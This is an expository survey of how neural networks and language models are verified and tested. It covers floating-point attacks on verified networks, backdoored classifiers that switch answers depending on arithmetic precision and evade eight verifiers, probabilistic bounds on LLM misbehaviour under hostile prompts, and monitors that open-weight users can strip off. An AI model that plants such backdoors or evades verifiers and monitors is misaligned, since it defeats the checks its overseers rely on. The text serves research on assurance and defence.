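Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find counterexamples to properties that a verifier had reported as proved. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just reported the network as robust around it. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted image closest to changing class, and added random changes of at most two ten-millionths until the running network misclassified it. They tried 32 images from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, with five ways of computing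 the same network. The attack worked in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 used Winograd, a fast method of computing convolutions on graphics processors.

These images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier would accept. In the hardest case where the attack worked, the correct class had led by only 0.00032 before the random changes. A proof with a comfortable margin is therefore much harder to overturn on an ordinary network. But Jia and Rinard warn against simply proving a slightly larger distance than needed, because a network's designer can enlarge the errors at will.

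In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks of that kind. Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, so they correctly bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness would mean correctly bounding what the deployed network outputs on whatever machine runs it.

To show the difference, they added a node to a digit classifier that computes a sum like the one above. The sum's result depends on the machine's precision, and the rest of the network uses it to switch between right and wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another network's accuracy depended on the order of additions. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, it scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11%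 in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them caught the easiest of three backdoors based on the order of additions, but none caught the hardest one or the backdoor based on precision. The hardest one is less of a concern in practice because none of the eight environments they tried triggered it. The precision backdoor is a realistic danger for a company that relies on a verifier to check a network bought from an untrusted supplier.

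Szász and colleagues attribute the term "implementation gap" for this problem to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Engineers can narrow the gap by fixing the precision and the order of operations in the deployed system and having the verifier follow both exactly. They then have to keep that setup, because switching to a faster chip or updating a library can invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network to coarse numerical steps, so that rounding the result to the nearest step removes the error.

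Floating-point error also affects how the organisers of VNN-COMP judge counterexamples. In earlier years they allowed a counterexample to miss the constraints by a small tolerance. For example, the tiny network from the previous section outputs the absolute value of x, so its output y is at most 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 would have counted as a counterexample to this true property, so one tool could have proved the property and another refuted it, with both correct under the rules.

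Since 2026, the organisers have required the input to lie exactly within the specified range. They compute the output themselves with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks, and allow it to fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001, because the tool may have rounded differently. Such a near miss earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. In the example, a tool that returned x = 1 could earn those points even though the property is true. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that the result in a case very close to the boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network.

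### Proofs about transformers and language models

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its central operation is attention. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It multiplies one token's query by the keys to get scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

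In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) see softmax as the main obstacle for verifiers, since each weight depends on every score. They proved that when a verifier knows only a range for each score, the worst case has each score at either the top or the bottom of its range. After sorting the tokens by their effect on the output, the verifier needs to check only one more of these combinations than there are tokens, which for 49 tokens is 50 instead of about 560 trillion.

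This raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 46.5% to 92.5% on a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, when each pixel could change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a similar network with 16 tokens that classifies all ten digits, the share was only 1.2%. Most of these experiments used floating-point arithmetic, although the soundness theorem assumes real numbers.

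Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes the difficulty instead to the multiplication of queries by keys. If the query is fixed and each of the other tokens varies within a box, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard with only two tokens. Ataei computed bounds for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and they were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. But each bound covers one head in isolation, so together they aren't a proof about the text the model produces.

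*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the whole of GPT-2 small. The results cover small changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These changes are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the results don't cover replacing even one word. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. They describe these results as sound, and their searches found no counterexample, but an estimate from samples can be too low. They also have a fully proved bound, but it is much looser.

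The certified distance can also be far smaller than the distance at which a model starts to fail. *WARP* (2026) computes certificates for repaired versions of BERT and DistilBERT, two models that classify text. In random tests, labels first changed at 25 to 400 times the certified distance. Most of the difference comes from a loose bound, although random tests can also miss failures at smaller distances.

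Some researchers change a model so that they can prove properties of it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a short symbolic program and proves several properties of the resulting three-connection circuit on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

*LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers with billions of parameters whose design limits how much a change to the input can affect the output. Suppose a change of length d to the input can move the list of class scores by at most d. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2 · d. If the top class leads by 0.5, no change shorter than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can alter the result. Engineers can calculate this guarantee from the scores without any search, but it depends on the design and isn't available for an ordinary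 model of the same size.

Researchers have proved results about language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the proofs concern the models' responses to individual prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. BEAVER, a verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of each response, starting with the most likely. Suppose it has found that responses with a total probability of 0.60 pass a check, responses with a total probability of 0.15 fail, and the remaining 0.25 is unexplored. The probability that the model's response passes is then between 0.60 and 0.85. BEAVER can stop at any point and the bounds will hold.

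Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the response passes with a probability of at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. If the bounds on that probability lie on both sides of 0.9, they leave the prompt unclassified. They tested 300 prompts per task, each with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. In one task, the models completed computer code, and a rule-based checker searched it for insecure patterns. In the other, the models continued provocative text, and Detoxify scored the continuations for toxicity.

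| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Most of the decisive results for the larger models are proofs that they misbehave. A "safe" prompt may still fail one time in ten. The responses in both tasks were at most 32 tokens long, about a sentence or two. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so the method won't easily extend to a long medical consultation. The bounds also apply only when the model picks tokens according to its unmodified probabilities, and many products modify those probabilities.

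When the prompts are a random sample, BEAVER can also support a claim about the population they came from. A third task tested whether models would reveal email addresses from Enron's records. With 95% confidence, each model had a more than 10% chance of revealing one on at least 42% of the prompts in the population that Wadhwa and colleagues sampled. This statistical result applies to their collection of hostile prompts, and real users may write very different ones.

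### The model of the world

A proof about a machine that moves needs a description of how the machine and its surroundings behave. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a small network controls a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The verifier must show that a quantity similar to energy keeps falling, so that the drone settles at its target. To keep the problem manageable, the designers replaced the equations of flight with another small network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore covers only a drone that flies exactly as this second network predicts, and a real drone will fly differently in gusts or with a worn propeller.

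Another benchmark replaces the camera of an aircraft on a taxiway with a generative network. The network generates each image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. If rain on the lens or a parked truck produces a view that the network can't generate with any values of those two numbers, the proof doesn't cover it.

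Engineers can measure how well a model of a vehicle matches the real one. Nobody has a comparable model of a society, which would be needed to prove, for instance, that a widely used chatbot will not help anyone cause a disaster.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want proof to be the basis for controlling very capable AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) build on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful but untrusted AI system could write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a short, simple checker could then verify the proof. The AI system's intentions wouldn't matter, because even a very intelligent system can't prove a false statement in a sound proof system.

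*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) bases safety guarantees on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA began funding work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The plan included a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems.

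*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong proof-based guarantees are out of reach for the most important AI threats. A proof is about symbols, so a strong guarantee about the physical world needs a very accurate model of it and precise measurements of its starting state. Proving that a system can't help to make a dangerous virus, for example, would require modeling how molecules affect human bodies. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models soon enough to help. A buyer can check a proof on a laptop, but has to inspect the actual machine to know whether the proof applies to it.

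Dalrymple and colleagues already concede part of this, since the certificates in their framework hold only relative to the world model and can give a probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Defenders of the framework can also answer that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it is cautious. Engineers can prove that a car stops in time by using a deceleration that the brakes will always achieve, without modeling the physics of rubber on asphalt. The proof then holds for every car that brakes at least that hard.

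This answer works well for brakes, where engineers can measure a safe lower limit and leave a margin, but it is much weaker for the effects of text on people, where nobody knows of a limit that is both true and useful. A rule that assumes any sentence might cause harm would forbid every answer. So Dickson seems right about broad claims such as "this chatbot will not harm society", but the case for proof is strong when engineers can bound a machine's physical behavior. The claim that AI will make proofs easy to produce is also plausible, but easier proofs don't supply a missing specification or correct a false model.

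### Proving a small filter around the network

Engineers can avoid the problem of scale by leaving the large network unproved and proving a small program that can overrule it. Suppose a network controls a car's speed, and a filter checks its commands five times a second. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v · t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is about 19 metres. Before passing on a command, the filter predicts the speed and the gap to the obstacle ahead at the time of the next check. If the gap would still be at least the stopping distance, the filter allows the command. Otherwise it applies the brakes.

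The proof is by induction. Suppose the car starts with enough room to stop. Every command that the filter allows leaves enough room at the next check, and if the filter brakes instead, the car stops in time. The car therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, and engineers can include rounding errors in it.

The filter still depends on its measurements and on its assumption about the brakes. On an icy road with a deceleration of 2 m/s², the car needs 51 metres to stop instead of 19. If the gap comes from a camera network that has missed the pedestrian, the filter has no obstacle to brake for, and the original specification problem returns. A radar that measures distance directly helps, but it can fail too. The proof also doesn't show that the car is useful, since a filter that never let the car move could be proved safe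 in the same way.

### Monitoring the specification at run time

A run-time monitor checks whether the system meets its specification while it operates, for example whether the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds of every command. The monitor needs no model of the network and works with networks of any size, because it examines only the current run. It can also check the assumptions behind a proof. If the filter's proof relies on the car slowing at 6 m/s² but the car slows at only 3, the monitor can limit the speed until the road improves.

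A monitor can report a violation only when it has occurred or is about to. That is enough if the system has a safe fallback and time to use it. A car at 30 km/h usually has both, but an aircraft close to landing may not. The monitor must also be able to observe the property it checks. It can measure a delay in the brakes, for example, but can't determine from the car's own data that the car failed to detect a pedestrian.

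Companies use similar monitors on chatbots. A second program examines each response before the user sees it. A proof can show that every response passes through the monitor, but not that the monitor recognises every harmful one. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can remove the monitor.

### Checking what the system produces

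When a model's output is formal, people can check it without knowing anything about the model. For example, a language model may write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the kernel is correct and the proof adds no other assumptions. This is true even if the model guessed or was trying to deceive.

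A proof does not establish that the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose somebody asks a model for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. To rule this out, the theorem must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A careful reader will notice this omission in a specification for sorting, but the specification of a payment system may run to hundreds of pages, where a similar omission is easier to miss.

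Simpler checks on code give weaker assurance. The rules in the BEAVER experiments search for known insecure patterns, so passing means only that the code matches none of them. No program can decide for every piece of code whether it is secure, because security depends on everything the code might do when it runs.

The check also has to apply to the final output, because a model can draft code that passes the security rules in its reasoning and then break those rules in its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In many cases the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rules. In 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer had a more than 10% chance of breaking them.

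## How much a run of passed tests can show

When engineers can't prove a property, they run the system on a sample of inputs and count the failures. If the sample resembles real use, they can calculate from the count an upper limit on how often the system fails.

### A run of tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and engineers test it on n uses chosen independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening:

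(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for complications that no patient in a trial has had, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes.

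The braking system that stopped in all 300 track tests has an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate. For a chatbot that gives 3,000 acceptable answers in 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%. If people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 100,000. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the engineers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

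The 95% describes the method, under which a system that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. It isn't the probability that this chatbot fails less than 0.1% of the time, which also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand.

Most public safety tests for language models are too small to show that a model gives harmful output on no more than 0.1% of prompts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT test set. A clean result on 520 prompts allows a rate of up to 0.57%, and a clean result on the largest set in the review, with 2,100 prompts, allows a rate of up to 0.14%.

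A single failure raises the number of test runs needed to show that a system is reliable. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing control policies learned by trial and error, calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If one run fails, the same method requires 77 runs in total.

The engineers also have to choose n in advance. If they look at the results after every test and stop when the limit seems low enough, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and this bound is valid whenever they stop. A rough estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred once in 3,000 sessions,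 the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 0.4%.

### The error in a score

Most tests of language models produce a score, such as 80% correct on 500 questions. Another 500 questions of the same sort would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures this variation:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, either side of the 80% score, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Another model that scores 82% on the same test may be no better.

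The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a much larger population of possible questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that many tests break this assumption because their questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so each further question adds little information. When Miller allowed for the groups, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is what roughly 1,000 independent questions would give.

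Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar limit. It averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but doesn't show how the model would do on other questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking everything twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. A team that asks 100 questions 30 times each has 3,000 answers, but can't use 3,000 as the sample size, n.

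The formula itself also becomes unreliable for small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is 0 and the formula gives an error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When small tests also have grouped questions, even Miller's correction gives intervals that are too narrow, so they prefer Bayesian methods.

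### What the calculations assume

An upper limit of 3/n applies to real use only if four assumptions hold, and all four are hard to meet for AI systems. The tests must follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Their outcomes must be independent, the system must stay the same, and the test oracle must be correct.

**The operational profile.** Suppose the medical chatbot fails on 0.01% of questions that list the patient's medicines and on 2% of questions that omit them. If all 3,000 test questions list the medicines, the chatbot has a 74% chance of passing them all. If 10% of real questions omit the medicines, it fails on about 0.2% of questions in use, twice the limit inferred from the tests.

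Users also change their behaviour. Early users may be careful and later ones less so, and people who have had good answers about colds may start asking about chest pain. If the share of questions without medicines rises from 10% to 40%, the failure rate rises to 0.8%, even if the chatbot stays the same. Attackers distort the calculation more, because once they find a prompt that works, they repeat it and share it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

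Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Engineers who stage 300 pedestrian crossings on one dry afternoon, using one dummy, learn little about how the car responds on wet roads or to pedestrians in different clothes. Test writers often produce thousands of questions from a few templates. At worst, all questions from the same template pass or fail together. In that case, 3,000 passed questions from 30 templates provide only as much evidence as 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

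*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to be run on the same software version that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair is risky because it can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault could make the program. An engineer might change ten lines of a conventional program and leave the rest alone, but retraining a neural network can change every weight, so nobody can identify a part that the old tests still cover.

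Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests goes back to zero after each retraining. The team can reuse its 3,000 questions to test the new model only if the questions played no part in the retraining. If the developers trained the model on the questions it had failed, passing them now is little evidence of how it will do on other questions. A company that updates its model every month has a month to collect evidence about each version, and users may be talking to the next version before the analysis is finished.

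**A correct oracle.** If the doctors who check the chatbot's answers notice only half of the dangerous ones, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. In general, the limit becomes 3/n divided by the share of failures that the checkers catch, which is itself hard to measure. At five minutes per answer, one doctor needs 250 hours to check 3,000 answers carefully. An automatic checker is faster, but it may miss the same kinds of error that the model makes. Faulty test items and other mistakes that mark good answers wrong make a system look worse than it is.

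### Very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than 3,000 tests could show. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). This requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

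*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test whether a system meets a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. A single failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate, so a useful estimate would take longer.

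Reliability growth models extrapolate from how a program has improved as engineers removed its faults, but meeting a strict requirement can still take impractically long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the remaining faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, so later repairs improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system.

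They also asked what a person who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. Their Bayesian analysis puts the probability that it survives another t hours at

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer could give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without failure.

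Cheap computing weakens part of Butler and Finelli's argument, because a company could run a million copies of a program at once and complete 10¹⁰ hours of testing in just over a year. But computing power alone doesn't provide the realistic inputs each copy needs or a way to judge its outputs. Butler and Finelli noted that judging an output often takes longer than producing it.

### The 275 million miles

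Cars are a more familiar case, and the human record gives a natural target. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a test. A car with that death rate completes a mile without a fatality with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109. It completes n such miles with probability Rⁿ, so for a confidence level C of 95%:

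n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation rearranges the bound for tests with no failures, and dividing 3 by the death rate gives the same answer to within 1%. A fleet of 100 cars would need to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for two more demanding claims and for less serious events.

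| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

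The column headings give human rates per 100 million miles. For the second row, testers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths to estimate a rate to within 20%, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileages in the last row give testers an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. The required mileage is easier to reach once cars are in service. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in 46 days, but the public would be part of the test, and the company couldn't change the software while it ran. Estimating the crash rate takes far fewer miles than estimating the death rate, but using crashes as a substitute assumes that a car with fewer crashes also has fewer fatal ones. A driving system could avoid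 many minor collisions and still make a rare, deadly mistake at high speed.

### Using prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference lets them include this knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, which they then update with the test results. Few people could justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than they intended. Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less information, for example only that the engineers are 90% sure the failure rate is below some value. Of all the priors that fit this statement, it uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence in the system.

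Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and they want to be 95% sure that it is no higher than the human rate. Let ε stand for a tenth of the human rate and p for the human rate itself. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, where a bad car is most likely to pass. After n miles without a death, the confidence is

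0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. The engineers would need 159 million miles if they had been only 80% sure at the start, 300 million if they had been 50% sure, and none if they had been 95% sure.

The more confident the engineers already were in the system, the more test miles the method saves, so the case for the system depends on the basis for that confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, proposes combining road tests with evidence from other kinds of verification. Proofs about neural networks, however, usually cover only small regions of input, so they fall far short of establishing a death rate per mile.

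A company's past record is another possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After eight successes this is 90%. But the ninth system has to resemble the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. The argument is also nearly circular for rare failures, because someone would have had to collect hundreds of millions of miles on each of eight earlier driving systems to know that they met the target.

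Conservative Bayesian inference can drop some of the usual assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows a system's chance of failing to be different just after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases a few vehicles first and adds more as their safe operation justifies it. The early fleet needs to operate safely only for a short future period, and the evidence for that may already be strong enough.

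### Extrapolating from the tail of observed risk

A passed test normally shows only that the system did not fail, but testers can learn more about a language model. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a small chance of answering it. Testers can estimate that chance by repeating the request many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer from the model's token probabilities.

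In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest queries in a test set to forecast failures that haven't yet happened. They call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. In their data, the negative logarithm of the riskiest query's elicitation probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms are 13.8 and 11.5, a fall of one sixth. If the pattern continues, the next two values are 9.6 and 8.0, so the riskiest query in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 15,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a chance of about one in 3,000.

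Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts this pattern for a broad class of distributions. Jones and colleagues convert the probabilities of the ten riskiest queries to a suitable scale, fit a straight line to them, and extend the line.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones, were too low 72% of the time.

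A factor of ten is a large error for a safety limit, but a developer can act on the forecast before any failure has appeared. A clean run of 900 tests shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.33%. The forecast can also show when many tiny risks will add up. Jones and colleagues found cases where at least one harmful answer was likely over a large number of queries, though no single query was likely to produce one.

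Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other wording. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a keyword specific to each substance. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, correctly predicting in 75% of cases when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. A keyword is still a rough check of whether instructions would work.

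Other researchers estimate rare risks directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines model steering, which changes a model's behaviour from inside, with established methods for estimating the probability of rare events. Many of these methods use importance sampling, in which testers make failures more common and then adjust the estimate to account for the change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, so a developer who finds a prompt that causes a failure still doesn't know how often users will enter one.

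Tail extrapolation works only if the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million uses a day spans five. The line would bend if a few very unusual queries worked in a way that none of the tested ones did. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source. Real users' queries change over time, sometimes because attackers vary them on purpose, so a developer would have to keep refitting the line to fresh queries after release.

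## Benchmarks and what their scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish a table of benchmark scores with almost every new language model. The error bars described in the previous section show how much a score would vary if the benchmark used a different sample of similar tasks. They don't show whether the tasks test the right ability or whether the scoring is correct.

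The makers of a benchmark decide which ability to measure, collect tasks that require it, and choose a harness, the software that handles prompts, tools, memory and scoring during the test. Someone then runs the model, grades its answers and combines the grades into one score. A mistake at any of these steps changes the score, but readers can't detect the mistake from the score alone.

### Naming the ability

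Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

Suppose a benchmark uses multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam to test chatbots' medical ability. If it has convergent validity, chatbots that do well on it also do well on other tests of medical ability, such as advising actors who play patients. If it has discriminant validity, its scores don't correlate too closely with scores on tests of other abilities. Exam scores that rise and fall with scores on a general reading test may mostly measure reading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

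Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut those to 522. Then 29 experts kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. In 46 cases two experts reviewed the same paper, and they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the review's percentages are somewhat rough.

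About 78% of the papers define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from whatever data sets were at hand, and for another 27.0%, some did. Reusing tasks this way can distort scores. AIME, for example, is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME questions therefore doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and only 53.4% offer any evidence that the benchmark measures what they claim.

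Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the ability, including what the definition leaves out
- control for other skills that the tasks require, such as following a strict answer format
- choose tasks that represent the whole range
- report where tasks come from older data sets, and the limits of those sets
- check whether models have already seen the tasks
- report uncertainty
- analyse the errors that models make
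- justify the link between the score and the ability

One analysis of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, found it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. It found less support for treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score can't separate the three.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also relies on what the makers wrote about their benchmarks, but a benchmark can be good even if its makers never argued for it.

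### Collecting the tasks

Coding benchmarks seem to avoid most of these problems, because the ability is concrete and a program does the grading, but many of the tests used to grade one of them, SWE-bench Verified, turned out to be wrong. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before a human programmer fixed it. The model then changes the code, which has to pass hidden tests that serve as the benchmark's oracle. They check that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works.

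OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the model had no way of knowing. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the problem description doesn't request. For example, one description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

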